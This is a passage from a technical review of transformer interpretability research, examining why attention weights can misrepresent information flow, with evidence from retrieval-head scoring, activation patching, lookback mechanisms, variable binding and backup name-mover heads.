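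The paper illustrates the calculation with invented but typical numbers. The head gives "Kiasma" a weight of only 0.08, but this position adds 1.3 to the logit of "Yuki". The 12 tokens of the passage together add 4.7. The other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, which the scaling reduces to 0.23, so S is about 4.5. The rest of the text thus adds about twelve times as much to the logit as the passage does. A head can therefore score high because the passage contributes more per token, even when most of the head's total contribution comes from elsewhere.

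Gema and colleagues also show that the older retrieval score is a special case. When a head writes the output direction of whatever token it attends to, different tokens have nearly perpendicular output directions, and almost all the attention is on one position, φ_j is large only if that position holds the answer token, which is what the older score measures.

For the four-cell model, Logit-Contribution Scoring avoids both earlier mistakes. The original layer 2 head scores 0.97, the version with a zero value matrix scores 0, and the version with a sink still scores 0.12. The method finds heads that deliver the content, but it can miss heads that build the query. Both layer 1 heads score 0 because they write address bits into coordinates perpendicular to the answer coordinate. Yet without the head that copies the first address bit, the layer 2 query cannot distinguish cell 00 from cell 10.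 These cells store opposite bits, so the total in the answer coordinate is exactly 0.

It also misses a head whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. For the same reason, it may credit a head whose contribution later layers erase.

### What the ablations found

Gema and colleagues tested the method on six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. They measured ROUGE-L, the overlap between the generated and the correct answer, on 800 NoLiMa questions that they had not used to select heads. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, which scores 0.401 when intact.

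| How the 50 ablated heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |
| Same comparison, attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Older retrieval score, from literal tests | 0.292 |
| Older retrieval score, from NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads made little difference, with ROUGE-L staying between 0.358 and 0.402 however many were ablated. The attention-only control replaces φ_j with α_j but still compares the passage with the rest of the text. It accounts for about half of the improvement over the older score, from 0.292 to 0.148, without any information about the OV circuit. On this model, dropping the token match and comparing regions of the text therefore helped about as much as including what the head writes.

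The ablation replaces a head's query with a constant average vector, so the question can no longer steer the head's attention. It leaves the OV circuit unchanged. The damage shows that these heads need to attend to the right place, and the scoring method picks out the heads for which this matters most.

Removing heads that favour the answer will lower the answer's score whether or not they retrieve anything, so the test could be circular. To check this, the researchers ablated the heads with the most negative scores, which favour the answer mainly from outside the passage, and performance stayed near the baseline. With the top heads ablated, the model could still recall facts from training and do simple arithmetic, so the fall to 0.000 does not reflect a general breakdown.

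Logit-Contribution Scoring's advantage over the attention-only control varies by model. Each method chooses heads to ablate, and a lower score afterwards indicates a better choice. With 50 heads ablated, Qwen3-32B scored 0.077 under Logit-Contribution Scoring and 0.346 under the control, but the two methods did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. The control did better on Gemma-3-27B, which scored 0.118 under the control and 0.369 under Logit-Contribution Scoring with 20 heads ablated. Correcting for how later layers transform a head's output closed much of this gap at 50 heads, but made the choice of the first few heads worse.

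Results were also mixed on other tasks. On MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, ablating the top 50 heads of Qwen3-8B reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, ablating heads chosen by the older score reduced MuSiQue accuracy more.

Patching gives a different list of heads. For each head, Gema and colleagues ran the model without a usable needle and inserted that head's activation from a run with the needle. They measured how far this raised the answer's logit relative to its strongest competitor. Only two of the ten heads that scored highest under patching on Qwen3-8B, and three of ten on Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten under Logit-Contribution Scoring. They conclude that their heads matter as a group, but that a high score does not show that any single head is indispensable.

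An earlier method, from *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025), also took account of what heads write. It traced the answer's score backwards through Llama 3.1 and divided it among the heads, then selected those that contributed much more when the model answered from a supplied text than when it answered from memory. Removing 20 of these heads reduced recall about as much as removing 100 heads found by the older retrieval score. But the selected group includes heads that read the question or instruction, and removing the group also hurt answers from memory. Some of the damage may come from losing the question rather than the evidence.

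### Pointer heads and writer heads

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, separated attending from writing in models that process both images and text. In their test, a model is given five or six photographs between unrelated passages, then a question such as which of four captions describes the image that contains a zebra. All four captions mention zebras, so the model has to find the right photograph. They examined each head at the last mention of "zebra", using 6,000 questions and four models with 1,152 heads each.

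A pointer head gives the target image more attention than any other image. The best head in each model did so for 87% to 92% of the questions, compared with 18% by chance. (Park and colleagues computed these weights from the raw queries and keys, before the models add position information, so they only approximate the attention in the actual run.)

The writer criterion uses a small linear retriever, trained on each head's output, to pick the target out of 1,200 images. The retriever succeeded in 47% to 60% of cases for the best heads. For the median head it succeeded in 8% to 10%, still far above the chance rate of about 0.1%.

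In each model, the 100 best pointers and the 100 best writers shared only 35 to 47 heads, though unrelated rankings would share about nine. Even among heads that pointed about equally well, the writer score at the 90th percentile was four times that at the 10th. A head's attention to an image is therefore a poor guide to how well the image can be identified from the head's output.

To see which heads the models use, the researchers set the outputs of chosen heads to zero while the model processed a question about one of several images. The questions came from Visual Haystacks, a benchmark with questions such as whether the image with a sofa also contains a bottle. The most complete results are for a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows how removing ten heads of each kind changed accuracy, compared with removing ten random heads.

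| Images | Accuracy of intact model | Pointer and writer | Pointer only | Writer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.761 | −0.180 | −0.094 | −0.005 |
| 3 | 0.741 | −0.193 | −0.083 | −0.003 |
| 5 | 0.685 | −0.165 | −0.055 | −0.002 |
| 10 | 0.637 | −0.105 | −0.028 | +0.014 |
| 20 | 0.577 | −0.067 | −0.015 | +0.008 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so the effects shrink as the task gets harder. Removing heads that met both criteria did the most damage at all five image counts and all six numbers of heads removed, from 5 to 30. Removing writer-only heads hardly mattered. Their outputs contain information about the target image, which they get mainly from the image itself, but the model seems able to answer these questions without it.

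The four original models follow this pattern on average. In InternVL3.5-8B, however, the pointer-only heads mattered at least as much as the shared ones when there were five or more images and at least 25 heads were removed.

Some of the difference between shared and pointer-only heads may come from pointing rather than writing, because the shared heads also tend to be better pointers. The experimenters removed heads in order of pointer rank. For InternVL3.5-8B, the first ten shared heads rank between 1 and 14, while the first ten pointer-only heads rank between 5 and 30. Comparing heads with matched pointer scores and different writer scores would isolate the effect of writing.

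### Why heads chosen by attention can still be essential

*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) seems to point the other way. Li, Wang and colleagues selected heads by attention alone. They added up the attention from the question's tokens to the evidence, whether text or image, then subtracted the amount that remained when "N/A" replaced the question, to remove attention that the evidence attracts regardless of the question. They then switched off the top 5% of heads, 58 in Qwen3-VL-8B, and measured how accurately the model found a small image hidden inside a larger one.

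| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers | 22.8% |
| 58 heads with the most attention to the evidence | 0.0% |

The effect also appeared on questions about long documents. Removing the heads selected on four retrieval tasks lowered the model's score from 48.2% to 5.7% on one benchmark and from 71.2% to 8.9% on another. Removing heads at random lowered the scores to 32.2% and 52.6%.

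These results show that the selected group contains essential heads, but they do not show that attention alone makes a head essential. Li and colleagues switched heads off by setting all their attention weights to zero after the softmax, which removed the heads' output along with their attention.

The group probably also includes many heads that write. Park and colleagues ranked the heads of the same model, and 23 of the 58 best pointers are also among the 100 best writers. The two teams used different tasks and scores, so their lists may differ, but a group of this size could easily include most of the heads that matter. In this model, removing pointer-only heads had about the same effect as removing random ones.

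The fall to 0.0% may not come from lost evidence alone. A model that lost the evidence and guessed among the candidate images would sometimes be right, so a score of zero suggests that the model often gave no usable answer. Li and colleagues describe damaged models that reported missing information or rejected all the options. The controls also show that removing any 58 heads from these layers cuts accuracy by more than half.

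A narrower intervention gives better evidence of retrieval. The researchers blocked these heads only from passing information from the evidence to the question and the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% for text and again from 55% to 0% for images. The heads are therefore a main route from the evidence to the answer, although this test does not separate attending from writing, because the block stops both.

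### Right attention, wrong answer

If a head can attend to the right place without passing on the information there, a model should sometimes find the evidence and still answer wrongly. Results on Visual Haystacks suggest that this happens. With ten images, the best pointer head in Qwen3-VL-4B found the target 83.6% of the time, but the model answered only 67.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. A model that read the right image perfectly whenever this head found it, and guessed otherwise, would score about 92%. Part of the shortfall may come from failing to recognise an object in the right image.

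*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) uses errors on a memory task to study where the answer gets lost. Language models read a series of letters and report whether one matches the letter two or three steps earlier. The researchers trained a classifier on correct trials to read the answer from the heads' outputs, then applied it to misses, which are true matches that a model reports as "no match".

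In 41% to 57% of the misses, the heads attended to the right letter, but the classifier read the wrong answer from their outputs. In another 27% to 43%, the heads' outputs indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it. An attention map would look correct in both groups, and measuring the heads' outputs would reveal only the first kind of failure.

The correct value can still be present in the last layer when the model answers incorrectly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear classifier on the final residual stream in trials where the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one test with competing variables, the classifier identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. This shows that the value was present, but not that the model came close to using it, because a classifier can pick up information that has little effect on the output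 after passing through the model's output matrix.

Models that answer questions about images can also attend to the right place and still answer wrongly. According to *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), their deeper layers attend more to the relevant region of an image than to the rest, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Magnifying What Matters* (2026) found the same when models read text in images, though some models attended slightly less to the evidence when they answered wrongly.

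Both comparisons are easy to pass, because evidence can receive more attention than the average background and still receive less than one misleading detail. They also don't show whether the heads that attend to the evidence write anything useful from it.

Other errors do coincide with misplaced attention. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, attention to the correct option correlated with answering correctly at 0.34, or about 12% of the variance. Models attended much more to the correct option than to the others when they were right, but about equally to the correct option and the one they chose when they were wrong. Even in the quarter of cases with the most attention to the correct option, accuracy was only 35.7%, compared with more than 80% for people.

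*MM-OPD* (2026) gives examples in which a model lists the right values from a chart, then calculates with the wrong ones and attends more to those. This does not show that attention caused the mistake, because the paper measures attention from the answer back to the evidence. A model that has already selected a wrong value may attend to it only because it is using that value.

Wu and colleagues also saw attention fail in their original needle tests. Sometimes the retrieval heads attended to the wrong part of the text, and the model extracted irrelevant content. When the model invented an answer, those heads attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink.

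## Positions that hold a reference or a copy instead of the value

An attention weight applies to a position, and in the first layer it can be read as a weight on the token there, because each vector encodes only its own token and place. By later layers, earlier heads have added information from other positions to these vectors, so a head could write "Yuki" while attending to "Kiasma" in the NoLiMa question. Elhage and colleagues avoid calling these vectors embeddings partly because they believe the residual stream often reserves some dimensions for information from other tokens. Whatever a layer writes to the residual stream remains until a later layer deletes it.

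A later layer's attention map can therefore mislead in two ways. A head that attends to a cell's position may retrieve something other than the cell's content, and the content may reach the answer from another position that holds a copy.

A small change to the hand-built four-cell model produces both errors at once. A new head in layer 1 attends from each position to the one before it and copies the previous position's bit into a spare coordinate. The address codes move one place to the right, so that position 4 carries the code of cell 10, and the layer 2 OV circuit reads only the copied bits. With memory 0, 1, 1, 0 and address 10, the readout position gives position 4 a weight of 0.964. Position 4 is cell 11, which stores 0, but the total is 0.93 and the model correctly outputs 1. Flipping the bit in cell 10 changes the answer, but flipping the bit in cell 11 does not.

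Contribution weights don't correct the mistake. They assign 1.04 to position 4 because they divide a head's output among the positions it attends to, regardless of where the vectors at those positions came from.

### Query, key and value composition

The output of an earlier head can enter a later one through its query, key or value matrix.

In query composition, which the original four-cell model uses for its address bits, the earlier output changes the later head's query.

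In key composition, the earlier output changes the key at the attended position. Suppose the input listed the cells in random order, each as its address followed by its bit, so that 1 0 1 meant "cell 10 stores 1". A bit's position would no longer determine its address. Layer 1 would have to copy the two address tokens to the bit's position so that the layer 2 key computed there could include them.

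In value composition, the earlier output changes what the later head moves. In the shifted model above, for example, the layer 2 head moves bits that layer 1 has already moved.

Query and key composition change where the later head attends, so its attention map shows the change but not what caused it. Value composition can leave every attention weight in the later layer unchanged and alter only the information the head moves from the positions it attends to.

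The weights of a trained model partly indicate which heads compose. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output matrix of an earlier layer by an input matrix of a later one and call the product virtual weights. If the product is close to zero, the earlier layer's output has little effect on the later layer.

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trains small models on inputs with three names, two of them the same. The model must output the name that appears once. A model with one layer and one head gave each of the two candidates a probability of about one half. In a model with two layers of one head each, the second layer used the first layer's output mainly to compute its queries and keys. In layer 1, the position of the third name collected information for layer 2 by attending to different earlier names depending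 on their order.

### Two heads as one connection

Value composition joins two heads into one longer connection. If layer 1 moves information from position j to position k, and layer 2 moves it on from k to i, the combined weight from j to i is a sum over all the intermediate positions:

β_ij = Σ_k α_ik^(2) · α_kj^(1)

The vector that arrives is β_ij · x_j W_V^(1) W_O^(1) W_V^(2) W_O^(2), if we ignore normalisation and any MLP in between. The online summary *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* calls the two heads together a "virtual attention head", whose attention map is the product of their attention maps and whose OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices.

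In the shifted model, the connection from position 6 to position 3 carries the answer but barely appears in either layer's attention map. The layer 1 map has no entry there, and the layer 2 map has a weight of only 0.0003. The product of the two maps has a weight of 0.964 there, which is the layer 2 weight from position 6 to position 4 times the layer 1 weight from position 4 to position 3.

Multiplying attention maps covers only value composition, so it is not a general remedy. In the original four-cell model, the first address bit acts through a query, so the product gives position 5 almost no weight even though the answer depends on the bit there. The product can also show a connection that carries no information, if the second head reads coordinates that the first head did not write. There are also many products to inspect, since a model with twelve layers of eight heads has about 69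 billion chains with one head from every layer.

### Where transformers store the link between key and value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, tested whether trained models use key composition in associative recall. The input lists key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys. For the input A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the correct output is 3.

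The researchers replaced the relevant key with another token, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original activation at a single position in the input to the second layer and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability this recovered. In nearly all the transformers, restoring the value's position recovered 100% of it. The first layer had copied the key to the value's position, so the second layer needed no further information from the key's own position.

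This layout resembles a memory cell that stores its address beside its content. The second layer's attention should land on the position of the correct value. The match depends on the key, which is one position to the left, but the second layer need not attend to that position. Someone reading that layer's attention map would wrongly conclude that the key no longer matters.

Unlike the transformers, most of the state space models, which summarise the sequence in a running state instead of attending to earlier positions, stored no link at the value and retrieved directly at the query. Mamba, the best of these, reached 91% accuracy on the same task, compared with 100% for the transformers. The mechanisms still differed in a harder version of the task, where a grammar generates the text and a key can be several tokens away from its value. Mamba matched or beat the transformers there in some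 settings, so high accuracy does not show where a model keeps the link.

### Lookbacks

Large language models also store labels beside content, and they sometimes fetch a label before they fetch the content. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern a lookback. The paper distinguishes an "address" from a "pointer", although the two terms mean the same thing in the pointer task.

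A lookback begins with a source, which is information that identifies something, such as "second character". The model copies the source to two places. One copy, the address, is stored beside the payload, the paper's term for content that the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, is stored at the position that will need the payload. A head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. These match because they come from the same source, so the head retrieves the payload. In the four-cell model, the address is the code at cell 10, the pointer is the code that layer 1 gathers at position 6, and the payload is the stored bit.

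Prakash and colleagues suggest a reason for this arrangement. A language model processes a story before it reaches the question, and it cannot prepare for every possible question. Labelled content lets it postpone the work until it reaches the question.

In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The prompt ends with a colon, and the model produces its answer at that position.

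In the main experiment, the answer to the original prompt is "coffee", the second drink in the story. The counterfactual story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Its answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the colon with the one from the counterfactual run, one layer at a time. If the colon holds the answer itself, the output should change to "tea". If it holds only a reference to the first drink, the model should output "beer", the first drink in the original story, which is not the correct answer to either prompt.

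Both things happened, at different depths. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Patching beyond layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases. The model therefore carries a pointer at the last position for almost twenty layers and fetches the word between layers 52 and 56. (With stored bits, this experiment would be harder to interpret, because three possible outcomes need three different values.)

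According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first uses the character and container in the question to find the right drink, but fetches only its place in the order in which the drinks appear. The model then uses that place as a pointer in a second lookup, which fetches the word. Both lookups run from the colon to the same drink, so a map from either stage could have the same bright entry on "coffee", even though the word is fetched only in the second.

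Further patches located the other parts.

| Patched positions | Layers with the predicted effect | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story | 20–34 | Source |
| The two drinks | 33–38 | Address and payload of the first lookup |
| Final colon | 34–52 | Pointer for the second lookup |
| Final colon | Beyond 56 | The drink itself |

Patching the source changes the answer only if the vectors at the drinks are held fixed. When the researchers changed the source and let the rest of the model run normally, the answer stayed the same because the change spread to both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched. Holding the vectors at the drinks fixed kept the old address while the pointer changed. An experimenter who tried only the simpler patch could wrongly conclude that the source plays no part.

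A related gap appeared when the story included a sentence saying whether one character could see the other's actions. Patching that sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer positions changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, neither patch alone changed the answer, but patching both sets of positions together did. Prakash and colleagues explain that a single patch in those layers changes the address or the pointer but not both, so the two don't match.

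The coffee and tea experiment is strong evidence for a reference, since copying the answer could not have produced "beer". It is weaker evidence about the form of the reference, because with two drinks, any signal that separates the first from the second would give the same result. The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, and in Qwen with three characters as well. These tests still used short, regular stories that the models answered correctly. On BigToM, an existing collection of more varied stories, the pointer and the answer appeared at similar depths in Llama-3-70B, but the pointer occupied different directions in the residual stream, so a direction that carries the pointer in one kind of story may not carry it in another.

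### References by place, by partner and by identity

A reference such as "the second one" might work less well in a long list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups of related words and found that language models combine three kinds of reference. A positional reference gives the group's place in the list. A lexical reference gives the word in the question, so the model can look for that word's partner. A reflexive reference identifies the answer word itself, which the model must still find in the text before outputting it.

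The following pair of inputs distinguishes them. Each line names a person and something they love. The original question is what Tim loves, and the counterfactual question is what Ann loves.

| Place | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the counterfactual run into the original run. If the copied vector holds a positional reference, it points to the second pair, so the output should be "jam". A lexical reference points to Ann's partner, which is "ale" in the original run, and a reflexive reference points to "pie". If the vector holds no reference, the output should remain "tea".

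An output of "pie" is ambiguous because "pie" is also the counterfactual answer, so the patch may have copied the word. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" in the counterfactual with "cod", a word that does not occur in the original. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model output "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier vector held a reference that had no target in the original text, and the later vector held the word.

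The causal mask makes the reflexive reference necessary for some questions, even though it looks redundant. For example, the text might contain "Tim loves tea", followed by the question "Who loves tea?" Because "Tim" comes before "tea", the position of "Tim" can never receive a label for "tea", and a search for such a label would fail. But the position of "tea" can hold a reference back to "Tim". The "tea" in the question receives this reference from the first "tea" and passes it to the last position, which uses it to find "Tim".

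Tests that blocked attention support this route. In gemma-2-2b-it, a model with 2 billion parameters, the researchers stopped the question word from attending to its own earlier occurrence and the token after it. Doing this in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6% when the answer came before that occurrence. On an attention map, this connection would look like a head that matches identical words, although it carries a reference to a different word. When the answer came after the earlier occurrence, accuracy was still 90% even with the question word blocked from attending to any listed item in any layer. The lexical reference doesn't need this attention, because the question word itself supplies it.

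With 20 groups, the positional reference determined the output almost alone when it pointed to the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of outputs. Many of the rest came from neighbouring groups, which suggests that the reference is blurred rather than absent. Lexical and reflexive references compensated for the weaker positional reference. The lexical reference mattered most when the answer was the last word of its group, and the reflexive reference mattered most when it was the first.

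Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised these findings in a formula for each group's score. The positional reference adds a bell curve centred on the group it points to, and the curve is wider when that group is in the middle of the list. The other two each add a fixed amount to a single group. They fitted the formula to gemma-2-2b-it and compared its probabilities with the patched model's. The table shows the similarity, averaged over the three places the answer can have within its group.

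| Formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three references | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact positional reference | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Exact positional reference only | 0.44 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |

The paper's abstract reports the first figure as 95% agreement. This is the overlap between two probability distributions, not the share of answers that the formula predicts correctly, and a formula that ignores the input already scores 0.50. The distributions are also averages over 150 patches each, so individual prompts may fit less well. The comparison between rows is more informative. A purely positional account scores below the 0.50 baseline because it puts all its probability on one group, which is often the wrong one.

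The general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. As filler text between the groups increased the total length to 10,000 tokens, the lexical reference weakened and the positional one became more blurred, especially for the early groups.

The cells in the pointer task have no names, so a model can refer to them only by position. If a trained pointer model's reference were as blurred as the one in these lists, its attention would spread over the neighbours of the addressed cell. This would also produce a diffuse map, but it would cause errors unless later layers picked out the right cell, and the pointer model in *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* makes very few errors.

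### Values that travel through other positions

A model can also move the value itself through several positions before the last one reads it. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer on short programs in which this happens. The first 16 lines of each program each set a variable to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the 17th names the variable whose value the model must give. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line names z, the answer is 8. The model must follow such chains for one to four steps and ignore others that lead elsewhere.

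The model had 12 layers with eight heads each and learned in three phases. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only to answer with a digit and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model learned to output the number on line 1 or, in some cases, line 2. This is often the right answer because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. From about step 34,000, accuracy rose again and eventually exceeded 99.9%. Five more training runs with different random seeds went through the same phases.

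To trace the value, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain and patched the residual stream from the changed run into the original, one layer and position at a time. A patch succeeds if the model outputs the new digit. When the answer was not on line 1, the positions where patches succeeded followed the chain. In the example, the digit moves from the 8 to the b on the right-hand side of q = b, then to the q on the right-hand side of z = q, then to the z in the question, and then to the colon after it.

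Patching individual heads showed which ones move the digit. In the notation of the paper, 6.5 is head 5 in layer 6.

| Step | Main heads |
|---|---|
| First step of the chain | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| Second and third steps | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| To the final position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and third steps, so the model does not need a separate head for each step.

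The final position never has to attend to the 8. Patches on the variable in the question succeed in layer 10, so the layer 11 heads probably read the digit from that position, one to the left of the colon. Their attention maps would then look the same whichever line of the program held the answer.

The fully trained model still used the early shortcut. When the answer was on line 1 and the chain had at least two steps, the digit was already at the final colon after layer 1. The model cannot have followed the chain by then, so it must move the digit from line 1 to the end whether or not it is the answer, and later layers must override it when it is wrong. Wu, Geiger and Millière reach the same conclusion from how patching success developed during training.

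An attention map may show the shortcut more clearly than the general mechanism, even though the shortcut is the weaker method. The shortcut moves a number straight from its line to the readout position, while the general mechanism leaves no direct connection between them. Tests on programs of other lengths confirm the shortcut's weakness. Accuracy on answers from line 1 fell sharply when programs had fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, but answers from later lines stayed accurate in programs of 2 to 25 lines.

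In four-step programs, the traced signal disappeared after the second step, although the model still answered correctly. The digit may have travelled in several copies, so that replacing one was not enough. The model was also accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines. A relay that starts in layer 6 and advances one step per layer would run out of layers well before that. In a 16-line program, such a long chain leaves few wrong numbers to choose from, which makes the test easier than the chain's length suggests. The model may also shorten chains by passing references between lines before it moves any digit.

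There is some evidence that positions on the right-hand side hold both an address, which is the name of the variable on the left-hand side, and a value, which is a digit. At the input to layer 6, the researchers found 10 directions that predict the digit and 26 that predict the variable's name. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the predicted effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%.

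The model does not seem to keep a complete table of variables in one place. Linear classifiers applied to the vectors at the ends of lines recovered the full table at most 9% of the time and an assigned variable's value at most 31% of the time. Wu, Geiger and Millière conclude that no single vector holds the table in a form a linear classifier can read. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because they tested only the ends of lines and found the values elsewhere by patching.

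### Retrieval circuits that attention maps did reveal

Attention maps can be enough to work out a chain of lookups in a simpler model. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) studied models that receive pairs such as AB, BC and CD and, given A, must retrieve B, C and D in turn. Three models with 12 layers and one head per layer learned chains of three steps. Most of their heads did nothing useful, and the rest had attention patterns that Muşat could identify by eye.

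Muşat then checked each proposed circuit by replacing the attention maps. In the replacements, the useful heads put all their weight on the expected position, and the idle heads attended either uniformly or from each position to itself. The models' error rose from below 0.01 but stayed below 0.05. Removing any further connection raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89, except for connections in the first useful layer, whose removal left it at or below 0.1.

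In all three models, the first useful head linked the two tokens of each pair, so that a later head could find the second token by searching for the first. This is key composition again. After that step, the circuits were very different, although the models had the same architecture and task, so even a correct circuit from one model would have been a poor guide to the others. Each model used four heads where three would have been enough.

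The set-up made the maps readable. Each layer had only one head, so heads in the same layer could not share a step. The training targets also included every item in the chain, so the model had to output the intermediate items too. When Muşat trained models to output only the last item, none of 64 learned three-step chains, even with eight heads per layer. The maps only suggested the circuits, and Muşat accepted them after testing them by ablation.

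Muşat also proves a lower bound on depth that explains why copies accumulate at intermediate positions. Suppose a position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other holds. Each position starts with two pieces of information, its token and its place. One layer can at most triple the stretch of the chain that a position covers, so after t layers it holds at most 3^t + 1 consecutive pieces. Reaching the end of a chain of D steps requires 2D + 1 pieces, so it needs at least log₃(2D) layers.

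For 13 steps, the bound is at least three layers. Three may not be enough, but the bound allows a model to cover several steps of a chain in one layer, as the programs with 13 steps seem to require. However, the bound depends on its first assumption, which uniform attention does not satisfy, so a wide enough model could gather the whole input in one layer and use an MLP to follow the chain.

The maps were harder to interpret in a deeper model. Muşat trained one with 24 layers on chains of four steps, again with one head per layer. Its circuit contained several paths between the same positions, and reducing the model to that circuit raised its error from 0.031 to 0.045.

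## How several heads share, duplicate or cancel one lookup

Muşat's models had one head per layer, so a single head performed each step of a chain. In an ordinary layer, many heads write to the same position, and later layers receive only the sum of their outputs. That sum can match the result of a clean lookup even when no single head performs one.

Suppose a position needs the content of cell A, and two heads write to it. Head 1 splits its attention evenly between cells A and B, and its OV circuit multiplies what it reads by 2. Head 2 attends only to B and multiplies by −1. If A and B stand for the cells' contents, the sum is

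2 · (½A + ½B) − B = A

The position receives exactly A's content, yet neither attention map favours A, and their average gives A a weight of only 0.25 and B a weight of 0.75.

Ablating the heads one at a time doesn't clear this up. The table shows every case, with bits written as −1 and +1.

| A | B | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes | Sum | Sum without head 1 | Sum without head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
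| +1 | +1 | +2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |

With head 1 removed, the model answers incorrectly when the bits are equal and correctly when they differ. Removing head 2 makes the answer more confident when the bits are equal and leaves it undecided when they differ. In the middle two rows, head 2 supplies the whole answer without attending to A.

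Analyzing a single head can reveal cancellation between positions within it, but here the two heads have to be added together. Multiplying each attention map by its head's gain and then adding the maps gives the correct weights, 1 for A and 0 for B. This works because both heads write multiples of the same content. If their OV circuits wrote in different directions, neither head would have a single gain, and the combined map would depend on which part of the output we examined.

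Heads can also share a lookup without any cancellation. Suppose 20 heads each give the addressed cell a weight of 0.1 and the rest to a sink that contributes nothing. With a gain of 0.5, each head adds 0.05 times the stored bit, so together they add the full bit. If some other component pushes the answer coordinate by 0.48 in the wrong direction, the answer stays correct after any ten heads are removed and flips when an eleventh is removed. Removing heads one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters.

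### Backup heads

Duplication hides a head's role even when its attention map is clear. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either has a small effect, but removing both has a large one. A backup head is a more extreme case because it may contribute nothing until another head is removed.

A third layer added to the hand-built four-cell model can contain such a head. For simplicity, let the layer 2 head fetch the stored bit b perfectly. The new head gives half its attention to the addressed cell and half to the readout position. Its OV circuit adds twice the stored bit and subtracts twice the value x in the answer coordinate, so the head writes b − x. In the intact model, x equals b and the head writes nothing. Without the layer 2 head, x is 0 and the new head, with the same attention map, writes b and restores the answer.

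*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gave the first detailed case in a language model. It studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, on indirect object identification, the task of working out which of two people receives something. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's.

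Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the last position, mainly as a signal about where the first "John" is, which steers the final heads away from it. Three final heads, called name movers, then attend to "Mary" and copy it. Their average attention weight on the correct name is 0.59. When the researchers simulated full attention to a single name, the name movers' OV circuits put that name among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

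Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of these three heads, which look like the task's lookup heads, with averages from sentences about unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The researchers called the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

Before the ablation, four of the backups behave much like name movers, two attend to both names equally and copy both, and two mainly copy the wrong name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured, on its own prompts, how the backups take over when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 in the intact model to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

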